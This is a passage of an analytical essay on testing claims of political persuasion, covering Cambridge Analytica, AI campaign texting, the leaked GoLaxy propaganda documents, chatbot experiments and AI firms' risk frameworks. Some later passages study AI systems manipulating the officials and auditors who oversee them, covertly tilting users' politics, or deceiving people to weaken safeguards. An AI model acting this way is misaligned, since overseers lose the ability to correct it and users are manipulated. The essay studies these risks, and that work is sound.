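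The usual reply to Vinsel is that a firm can do harm even if it persuades nobody. This is plainly true of privacy. Cambridge Analytica used data about millions of people who had never agreed to share it, which would have been wrong even if every ad had failed. California's 2018 privacy law cites the company as one reason for passing it.

Karpf makes a similar argument about trust. He says politicians keep promises partly because they believe voters are watching, and they have less reason to behave if they decide voters are easily fooled. This is plausible, but Karpf supports it mainly by saying that researchers agree, which is weaker evidence than measurement. He also thinks exaggerating the power of propaganda makes the damage worse, which gives critics a reason to be careful.

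Laterza, a researcher in Norway, objects that sceptics focus on psychographics and ignore Cambridge Analytica's other methods. That's a fair criticism of anyone who thinks debunking the personality scores settles the whole case. But claims about each of those other methods need their own evidence. A critic can warn about stolen data without claiming that the data won an election.

### Six questions

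The first question is whether the seller randomly chose who got the message. Suppose half the people on a campaign's list vote, and its ads have no effect. If 10% of the list click on the ads, and 80% of those people vote because they were already keen to, then 47% of the others vote. A firm that compares the two groups can credit the ads with a gain of 33 percentage points.

A test should also compare the method with what the campaign would otherwise do. The political scientist Eitan Hersh found that in states that record party registration, adding consumer and social media data did effectively nothing to improve campaigns' models. A seller could make the same data look valuable by comparing it with no data at all.

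The next question is what the seller measured. Clicks and shares are easy to count and to fake. According to MediaWell, a Facebook page called Blacktivist, run by a Russian organisation, had 360,000 likes, more than the verified Black Lives Matter page. But nobody knows how much of the page's activity came from the organisation's own employees, who liked and shared one another's posts. When another of the organisation's accounts promoted protests against immigration, hardly anyone came. Even a real change of opinion may not lead to a vote or a donation.

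The size of an effect also depends on whom the seller counts. An effect of 10 points among the 1% of people who reply to a text is only 0.1 points across everyone the campaign texted. Both numbers are correct, but a seller's brochure will usually give the larger one.

A result should also hold up on new people. If a firm tests 20 useless ads, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). The firm could then honestly report that its best ad passed a test. Testing that ad again on people who weren't in the first test can expose the error. A model that predicts personality should also be tested on people whose data weren't used to build or select it.

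The fifth question is who can inspect the records. A regulator had to seize computers to establish that Cambridge Analytica had probably exaggerated the size of its database. To check a persuasion claim, an outsider needs the sample sizes and the results of failed tests as well as successful ones.

Finally, a claim can be compared with what the seller's staff say when they aren't selling. Cambridge Analytica employees doubted the company's work in internal messages, and Rinehart writes that people in political advertising had been discussing its bad data for years before the scandal. But private documents aren't always candid, because a report to a boss or a funder is also a sales pitch. Rid found the Social Design Agency's internal claims so badly supported that he wouldn't accept them as proof that it had done what it took credit for.

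Karpf suggests another check that requires no access to the firm. If psychographic targeting were as powerful as the company claimed, it should be making a fortune for gyms, which can count new members every week and don't have to overcome party loyalty. In the field experiments on beauty products and phone games, matching ads to personality had some benefit, so the method may not be worthless. But the effects were nothing like the mind control in the sales pitch, even though persuasion should be much easier in that market than in politics.

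### AI texting firms

The firms that sold AI texting to campaigns in the 2026 midterms made grand claims about their service but few about its effect on votes. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told NPR that his product was "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and would answer within 30 seconds in any language. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said that some people talked to its chatbot for hours. Aaron Sheeks of Akillion, which also works for candidates, said he wanted to put the microphone back in the voter's hand.

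All of this could be true even if no votes changed. The firms measure replies and conversations, and the person who chats for hours is an extreme case among the recipients of millions of texts. The firms gave NPR no randomised comparison. Records are hard to get because, according to the sellers, their clients prefer to avoid publicity. Santalucia said that candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce", the same phrase that Cambridge Analytica's chief executive used for personality profiles. Santalucia's other reason was that nobody knows yet how the public will feel about the technology.

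These firms would find it hard to run the most obvious experiment. Suppose 1% of people who get a text talk to the chatbot, and each conversation has a 4% chance of winning a vote. The effect across the whole list is 0.04 percentage points, and a reliable test would need about 24.5 million people in each group. Vector Political had sent only 2.5 million texts by July.

A better design copies the placebo scripts that canvassers use. When a voter replies, the software would randomly assign her to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or to one that only explains how to vote. Because everyone in the comparison has agreed to talk, detecting a 4-point effect would require only about 2,450 people in each group to answer a later survey. If one person in five answered, the test would take about 24,500 conversations, roughly as many as Vector Political reported.

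If the chatbot works that well, giving half of those people the placebo would lose about 490 votes across all the campaigns, and a campaign in a close race might reasonably refuse. But firms could run the test in safe seats, and a good result would be far more useful to them than a story about a voter who chatted for hours.

The critics NPR interviewed haven't tested much either. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which does organising and fundraising for progressives, said the risks of AI texting outweigh its benefits because a chatbot might give voters false information or say something horrible in the candidate's name. Those are real risks, but he gave no estimate of how often they happen, and his firm sells campaigns another way of reaching voters.

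Chatbots raise a privacy concern whether or not they persuade anyone. They collect what voters tell them, and campaigns use that information to shape later messages. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first text that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant, but that disclosure doesn't cover what will happen to what the voter says.

### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Beijing firm that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, which a disgruntled employee seems to have leaked. In the documents, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that collects data about people, writes messages aimed at them and spreads the messages through fake accounts. Many people saw this as Cambridge Analytica's method with modern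 AI.

The first accounts were dramatic. Goldstein and Benson wrote in a guest essay that AI propaganda was already "operational", according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* described an "AI persona army" of fake people, each tailored to a single target and run by DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

However, most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. In an October 2025 podcast, *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein said the documents mostly described older kinds of neural network. He and Benson had found GoLaxy's partnership with DeepSeek on the company's website, and extrapolated from it to what the system might become.

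The evidence that GoLaxy can collect data is good. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. The analysis found 170 profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan.

Sending propaganda is harder, and GoLaxy admits in the documents that it has trouble creating large numbers of convincing accounts without the platforms noticing. To avoid detection, it planned to give each fake person a separate device, which makes every extra account more expensive. Ohlberg (2026) adds in *Outsourcing Influence* that GoLaxy struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money.

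| What GoLaxy claims | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|
| It can run hundreds of humanlike accounts from one dashboard | Doublethink Lab confidently identified four accounts (The Online Citizen) |
| Its system can find targets and counterattack rapidly | Fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing, and people still run most operations (Ohlberg) |
| It has profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress | American officials saw no GoLaxy campaign in the United States (The New York Times) |
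| GoPro "has already produced certain political effects" | Nobody has measured its effects (Rozenshtein and colleagues) |

Four is a minimum count of the fake accounts, because the best ones go undetected. Doublethink Lab recognised two of the four only because GoLaxy's engineers had followed or befriended them.

Some evidence suggests that GoLaxy used its methods. According to the documents, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies and pushed messages that played down opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that could exploit divisions among voters, but The New York Times could not tell whether GoLaxy had automatically written or sent any propaganda. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. After the newspaper asked for comment, the firm began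 removing references to its national security work from its website. The removals make the denial harder to believe, but they are evidence about GoLaxy's clients rather than its effectiveness.

Former American officials said that spy agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's work with Chinese intelligence, but *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) still describes it as a firm that "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and the military.

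There is almost no evidence about what effect GoLaxy's work had. China eventually gave up its Covid policy in the face of public opposition, and the Taiwanese party that GoLaxy had worked against kept the presidency. Like Trump's victory, these outcomes are poor tests of whether the persuasion worked. Benson pointed out that the party might have won by more if China had left the election alone. He also said that nobody had objectively analysed GoLaxy's claims of success in Hong Kong.

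Renée DiResta, who has studied influence operations for years, said in the same discussion that Chinese contractors tend to brag about how many messages they post. She said she could write a bot that posts 200,000 messages an hour, but that wouldn't mean anyone had read them. Most of the accounts in the Chinese networks her team studied never got a reply.

GoLaxy looks a lot like Cambridge Analytica. It has plenty of data, has done some real work, and makes claims about influence that nobody has checked. Unlike with Cambridge Analytica, outsiders can read much of the evidence without waiting for a regulator, because *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, put the leaked files online. But even a complete set of pitch documents wouldn't include a controlled experiment.

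### Academics and AI laboratories

Researchers also make claims about persuasion and benefit from striking results. To explain why GoLaxy worried him, Goldstein described an experiment in which his team took people's details from LinkedIn and had a language model write each person an email about presenting a paper at a faraway event. An AI voice then phoned to follow up. He said 70% to 80% of people clicked the link.

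Goldstein's result is alarming if the danger is hacking, where a click may be all the attacker needs, but it is weak evidence about political persuasion. He gave no sample size and no comparison with an ordinary email, and being curious about an invitation is very different from changing your mind. He and Benson are also developing ways to detect AI personas, so they have a professional interest in the threat. Their claims may still be right, but they need the same checks as GoLaxy's.

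*Five Myths About Influence Operations*, which analyzes 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns, reports that many accepted claims in this field rest on a single campaign or on comparisons without controls. Others rest on statistical significance in huge samples, which means little by itself. With a million tweets in each of two groups, a difference of about 0.14 percentage points is enough to be statistically significant.

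Many academic studies also use perceived persuasiveness (how convincing people say a message is) instead of measured persuasiveness (how much the message changes their opinions compared with a control group). Ratings are easier to collect because they require no control group or follow-up. But people tend to give high ratings to arguments they already agree with, and those arguments have little room to change their opinions.

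Simchon and colleagues defended ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41. Even if that correlation held when comparing one message with another, the higher-rated of two messages would be the more persuasive one only about 63% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.41)/π, assuming bell curves). Other ratings can mislead too. The design of the fundraising chatbots affected people's trust but didn't consistently affect their donations.

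The large chatbot experiments do much better on these questions. They randomly assigned participants and measured opinions, and sometimes real petition signatures or donations. They are weaker on who was studied, because nearly all participants had agreed to take part for pay, and on independence, because Hackenburg led so many of the experiments.

AI laboratories are harder to judge, because it isn't obvious which result they would prefer. A company might like to show that its model is persuasive, to impress investors or advertisers, or that it isn't, to reassure regulators. In a randomised experiment on relationship advice, Google DeepMind found that people felt no closer to a personalised chatbot than to an ordinary one. The random assignment is a better reason to believe this result than Google's motives are to dismiss it, even though the result could be convenient for a company that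 holds a great deal of personal data.

The bigger concern is whether anyone else can repeat the work. Outside researchers can test a public model, as Chen and colleagues did with models from four companies, but they can't test one that a laboratory hasn't released or see results the laboratory chose not to publish. Anyone who relies on a laboratory's study of its own unreleased model therefore has to take more on trust, whether the result is frightening or reassuring.

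### Where the checks fail

These tests work best on firms that want customers to know about them. A covert operation will never publish a trial, and outsiders can't count its accounts or compare people who saw its messages with people who didn't. Finding its arguments in public debate is weak evidence that the operation persuaded anyone. Rid notes that operations like Doppelganger often repeat what real people were already saying. DiResta thinks the origin of a message is clear only in rare cases, such as when an operation takes credit for a hashtag that then spreads.

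A campaign whose chatbot wins votes has a strong reason to hide that from its opponents, so a texting firm's silence about its results could mean that its product is useless or that its clients want to keep an advantage.

A firm's silence counts more against its product the more likely the firm would be to publish evidence if the product worked. To take an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a texting firm's chatbot wins a useful number of votes. If it does, the firm would publish a favourable trial half the time. If it doesn't, the firm would still publish one 10% of the time, through luck or selective reporting. If the firm publishes nothing, the forecaster should lower her estimate to 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 19%. But if she started with the same 30% estimate for GoLaxy, which would publish nothing whether or not its product worked,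 its silence should leave that estimate unchanged.

Better evidence about covert operations would have to come from researchers who can find the fake accounts while they are still active. Benson says his group is working on this and then hopes to design experiments to estimate what people would have believed if nobody had targeted them.

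## What the case can and cannot tell a forecaster

Until somebody runs such experiments, a forecaster has to reason partly from past cases. Cambridge Analytica seems relevant because it also promised to sway voters with data and software. The case is a good reason to doubt claims about personal targeting. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots that argue with people, and almost no evidence about an AI system that advises the same official every day.

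### The argument from overhype

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. They see this as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions overreact to each new technology. People feared that radio would allow mass manipulation of public opinion, and that Photoshop would leave nobody able to tell real pictures from fake ones. Later they feared microtargeting and Cambridge Analytica. Simon and Altay think society adapted to the earlier technologies and will adapt to AI.

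Simon and Altay's list of past false alarms would be a fairly weak argument without their explanation of why the alarms keep proving false. People rarely change firm political views because of something they read. They have limited attention and choose sources they already trust. Even shoppers respond weakly to advertising. One meta-analysis found that spending 1% more on ads typically raises sales by only about 0.1%. These limits come from people rather than any particular technology, so a better language model would face them too. If that's right, a forecaster can expect a small effect without knowing how the model works.

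In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon later applied the argument to the chatbot experiments. He accepts that chatbots can change opinions, but points out that researchers paid the participants to talk to the chatbots. He also thinks that the "myth" of microtargeting, which spread with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, has returned in fears about AI.

The elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's people could vote, looked like a good test of the risk from AI persuasion. One commentator had predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes widespread predictions of a "deepfake deluge" of misleading AI-generated pictures, audio and video. In a large survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale. Simon and Altay collected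 counts of the AI-generated content that actually appeared.

| What people checked | Share made with AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| The News Literacy Project's examples of American election misinformation | about 6% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Fact-checked election misinformation on Meta's platforms | under 1% |

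At the end of 2024, everyone on the final call of one expert working group admitted they had expected AI to play a bigger role.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, made the same mistake earlier. In a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like, he predicted a vast increase in AI propaganda. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this". He added that the true effect is still unknown and could be anything from negligible to as large as he had feared, because the people who run bot farms don't publish papers.

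Some writers think the alarm was justified. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) says generative AI played a major role in the 2024 American campaign. Its examples include a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump, which he reposted, and fake pictures of Trump being arrested. These examples show that people on both sides used AI, but they don't show that it changed any votes.

### What the 2024 elections tested

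The 2024 elections are good evidence against the fear of deepfakes but much weaker evidence about persuasion, because hardly any campaign seriously tried to persuade people with AI. Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that most campaign teams used it for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails and managing events. Simon and Altay say that such limited use necessarily limits the effect AI could have had. They are right about 2024, but for the same reason we can't learn from that year what would happen if campaigns used AI more seriously. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) finds that use has since grown and that campaigns fail to disclose it.

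The percentages in the table measure how much misinformation people made with AI, not how much influence it had, and one convincing fake could matter more than a thousand that nobody believed. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and his pro-Russian opponent won. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explain both the result and the recording's popularity. They may well be right, but we can't tell from the result alone whether the recording changed the outcome, just as we can't tell from Trump's victory whether Cambridge Analytica helped him win.

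Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces, such as unusual gaps between polls and results. That argument works for large effects, but polls often miss by a few points, so a shift of half a point would be invisible. Both authors accept this, and say that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

A short list of false alarms can't justify much confidence about the next alarm. Suppose a forecaster counts radio, television, Photoshop, microtargeting and deepfakes as five technologies that people feared would upend elections but that didn't. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate of real alarms as equally likely, puts the chance that the next alarm is real at (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or about 14%. Even after 20 false alarms, the chance would be about 5%. These numbers depend on which technologies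 the forecaster counts, and someone who already expects another false alarm can easily choose a list that supports that expectation.

### Is the company the right comparison?

One reply to Simon and Altay is that Cambridge Analytica offered only claims, whereas researchers have measured the effects of chatbots in randomised experiments. A forecaster who distrusted the company because it had no evidence can't dismiss language models for the same reason.

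The technologies that Simon and Altay compare also resemble each other more in the fears they raised than in how they worked. Radio, Photoshop and Cambridge Analytica's ads could not answer a voter's objection. A canvasser can, which makes canvassing a closer match to a chatbot. In experiments, canvassing rarely changes votes close to a general election, but it works better on ballot measures. These results don't justify panic about chatbots or dismissing them altogether.

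Another reply comes from the record of AI forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most had been too low. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. When Todd wrote in October 2026, AI seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems the month before, though formal validation could take several years.

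AI company leaders have much the same motives to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica's chief executive had, but by Todd's count they were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted would take six months took between six and 18. So a forecaster who automatically discounted anything an AI company said about its models' abilities would have done badly.

Not all AI forecasts were too low, though. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%.

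Todd found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Similarly, Kokotajlo's essay predicted the rise of AI agents fairly accurately but greatly overestimated AI propaganda. AI capabilities have tended to arrive sooner than people expected, while some of their predicted effects on society have been slower or smaller. A chatbot's persuasiveness in an experiment is one such capability, but whether the chatbot changes an election also depends on voters, campaigns and the companies that control access to people.

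One part of a sceptical assessment can become outdated while another holds up. In September 2024, the review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* judged that language models' greatest potential at the time was to produce persuasive messages cheaply, at a roughly human level. It also reported that none of three studies had found a significant benefit from targeting those messages. Two years later, chatbots were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, but researchers had still found only a small average benefit from using personal data.

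### Separating the message from the targeting

The review's two judgements aged differently because they concerned separate parts of persuasion. One part is a message's effect on people in general, and the other is the extra effect of targeting it at a particular person. Cambridge Analytica's special claim was about targeting. Its inaccurate personality scores, its small number of ads and its failure to compare them with an ordinary ad are all reasons to doubt that targeting added much.

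Conversation raises *b*, because a chatbot can make many arguments and respond to what someone says, so it can persuade them without prior information about them. A forecaster who learned that psychographic targeting had failed should therefore lower her estimate of *t*, but has little reason to change her estimate of *b*. Even for *t*, the case is not very strong evidence, since the company never published a measurement of it. Later experiments by others are better evidence that *t* is small.

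A large *b* isn't enough to make a campaign effective. Suppose everyone on a list sees an ad with *b* = 1 percentage point and *t* = 0.2. The average effect across the list is 1.2 points. Now suppose a chatbot has an effect of 10 points, but only 1% of the people on the list talk to it. Its average effect is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 points, so the ad does 12 times as much. (One point is generous for an ad. If its effect were only 0.13 points, the average for campaign contact near a general election, the chatbot would do nearly as well.)

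The table shows what happens when the campaign removes each of the chatbot's limits in turn.

| Change | Average effect across the list |
|---|---|
| None | 0.100 pp |
| Personal data add 0.43 points per conversation | 0.104 pp |
| Writing becomes free | 0.100 pp |
| Engagement doubles to 2% | 0.200 pp |
| Engagement rises to 12% | 1.200 pp |

Better data would win over about one more person in 23,000, and doubling engagement would win over one more in 1,000. If writing cost nothing, the campaign would save money but win over no one else unless it spent the savings on reaching people.

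Even if language models remove the limits Cambridge Analytica faced, they may not persuade many voters. The company relied mostly on ads, so reach limited it less than the ads' probably small effect. If everyone saw an ad, raising *t* from 0.2 to 1 point would raise the total effect from 1.2 to 2 points. For chatbots, reach is the main limit. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cited experts who thought the main bottleneck for fake content was distributing it rather than making it.

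The surest way to lift that limit is for voters to start the conversations themselves. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 survey across 46 markets in which 7% of people used generative AI for news. If 7% of voters had a conversation with an effect of 10 points, always in favour of the same candidate, the average effect across all voters would be 0.7 points, seven times that of the texting campaign in the example. For that to happen, the company behind the assistant would have to take sides or let somebody else do so. Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025 that no AI or platform company had said it would let political parties deliver tailored messages through its systems.

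A change in that policy would therefore matter more to a forecaster than another few points of persuasion in an experiment. So would a decision by the large messaging services to let campaign chatbots contact anyone, though people might learn to ignore the chatbots.

### Four different forecasts

The claim that AI will be dangerously persuasive could mean that a single conversation will change people's opinions a lot, that persuading a voter will become cheap, that AI will change the result of an election, or that it will gain influence over a few powerful people. These are separate forecasts, and the Cambridge Analytica case has different implications for each.

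The case provides almost no evidence about how well conversations persuade, because the company was not known for holding conversations with voters. Experiments with chatbots are much better evidence. Todd's findings also make it risky to assume that the models of 2026 are close to the limit of persuasiveness. But even a much more persuasive model would have trouble changing the minds of people who have known for years what they think of a candidate.

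The case is more useful for forecasting the cost per persuaded voter. Trump's campaign paid the company nearly $6 million. At $200 a vote, the cost Hewitt and colleagues assumed for ordinary advertising in a Senate race, that money would have bought nearly 30,000 votes. If the company won more votes than that, it was cheaper than ordinary advertising, but nobody measured how many it won. A forecaster should be equally wary of an AI firm that advertises its price per message or conversation, and should ask what it costs to find someone willing to talk.

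Whether persuasion changes who wins an election is harder to forecast because it depends on the margin. If the chatbot with an average effect of 0.1 percentage points gets that share of all voters to switch to its candidate, the margin moves by 0.2 points. If the candidate's margins in competitive races would otherwise be spread evenly between a 10-point loss and a 10-point win, the chatbot turns a loss into a win in 0.2 ÷ 20, or 1%, of those races. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, the share of races falls to a third of 1%.

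The chance that AI decides a particular election can be very different from the chance that it decides at least one of many. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of deciding each of 500 races. It probably won't decide any particular race, but it would decide about five overall, and the chance that it decides at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). This assumes that only one side in each race has a chatbot. If both sides have equally good ones, most of the effect should cancel out.

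Even if AI did decide one of those races, it would be very hard to prove. People will probably credit or blame AI for some close result anyway, as they did Cambridge Analytica in 2016. A forecaster should therefore decide in advance what evidence, beyond a headline, would support such a claim.

An AI system could influence a few officials without facing the limits that Cambridge Analytica faced. The company tried to influence large numbers of strangers with short ads. An official who consults an AI system every working day already reads its answers, so the system doesn't have to find a way to reach her. It could have months of her questions, so it doesn't have to predict her personality from her Facebook likes. It also needs to influence only one person. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers could use persuasion to influence important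 decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them.

Simon and Altay offer one reason to doubt that long contact would make AI much more persuasive. Even in close, long-term romantic relationships, there is little evidence that people substantially change their politics to match their partner's. Couples tend to agree mainly because people choose partners who already share their views. It isn't obvious why long contact with a chatbot would have a larger effect.

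This is a good argument about party loyalty, but it doesn't apply well to an official's work. An auditor deciding whether a strange test result matters probably has no lifelong attachment to either answer. She might reasonably trust a system that has been right the last hundred times. Simon and Altay themselves expect language models to gain some of the trust people give experts as the models become more accurate.

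Slow influence would also be hard to detect. Kokotajlo told Collier that a company trying to influence its users' politics would give its model only a very slight tilt, so the influence would come from a pattern across many conversations, not from any particular sentence. He doesn't believe companies are doing this, and he thinks it would be technically difficult because they would need to measure whether each person was being influenced. An experiment with a single 14-minute conversation can't reveal much about slow influence. The five-day relationship advice study is closer, but it tested personalisation and didn't have the AI pursue a goal of its own.

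### The costs of being wrong

A forecaster also has to consider what happens if people act on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Simon and Altay think that false alarms about AI are harmful. Such alarms can draw attention away from older threats to elections, such as restrictions on voting and the intimidation of election officials, and can lead governments to pass broad laws that restrict legitimate speech. And if people believe that AI can rig elections, they may stop trusting the results.

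Some evidence supports the last of these worries. In a study of the 2024 American election, four out of five people were worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI were more worried. That doesn't prove the news caused the worry, since worried people may look for such news. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a clearer example. After months of warnings about AI fakes, a claim went viral that real photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake, even though thousands of people had been there.

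Ignoring a real alarm could do more harm than acting on a false one. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the alarm is real. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × L is greater than C. At the 14% estimate from Laplace's rule, the loss has to be at least seven times the cost of the precaution.

Some precautions can pass this test while others fail it, so a single answer about whether to worry isn't very helpful. A randomised trial of a campaign chatbot costs little, and its results are useful even if the chatbot doesn't work. A broad ban on AI in political speech would have large downsides, including for candidates who use AI to translate their leaflets.

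Simon and Altay are more cautious about this than their title suggests. They accept that, in the long run, overreacting to AI may do less harm on average than underreacting. They also say that the warnings before 2024 may have helped keep that year's elections calm. This makes the calm harder to interpret, though campaigns' low use of AI suggests that precautions weren't the only reason for it.

A missed alarm also does more harm when no one can repair the damage. Voters who were misled can choose someone else at the next election, although a government can do a lot of harm in the meantime. If an AI system persuaded its overseers to ignore a serious fault, they might not get a similar chance to correct the mistake. Even someone who thinks this is unlikely therefore has a reason to study AI influence over overseers now.

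### How companies and the EU treat persuasion

The main AI companies explain in published frameworks which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but dropped persuasion in April 2025. Its recent models had already reached the "medium" level of persuasion risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

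Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. The fifth criterion is that the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. The framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

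OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company will deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

Election persuasion fits the five criteria poorly. Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is, but it is hard to estimate how many deaths or how much financial damage a changed election would cause. Campaigns could already persuade people in 2021, and most of a chatbot's effect fades within months. So the decision is consistent with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That definition is open to question, because an election can do lasting damage to a country without killing thousands of people.

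Influence over the people who oversee AI fits the criteria better, and the framework still covers part of it under other names. OpenAI lists "undermining safeguards" as an area for further research, which includes a model deceiving people to weaken the controls on it. Another research area, the ability to act independently for long periods, covers manipulating people into helping with something like a cyberattack. Both areas are narrower than persuasion in general, so a model could steer an official's judgement for months, using only true statements, without clearly falling under either.

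Critics disagreed about what the change meant. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader question for society and regulators. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought including persuasion had been one of the best features of the original framework, and noted that other companies' frameworks lacked it.

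OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported that the company was rewriting the framework because of Astra's hacking ability, not persuasion.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with the model.

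The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The stated reason is to protect people's autonomy and free choice. A campaign chatbot that argues honestly for a candidate would probably not fall under the ban.

However, the Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, because they could unduly interfere with the right to vote. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to meet extra requirements. A chatbot built to win votes would count as high-risk, while software that only plans a canvasser's route would not. Another EU law restricts the use of personal data to target political ads online. That law deals with *t* rather than *b*, so it applies more to Cambridge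 Analytica's method than to a persuasive chatbot's.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models comes closest to covering all four forecasts. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories should assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The manipulation it describes includes attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations.
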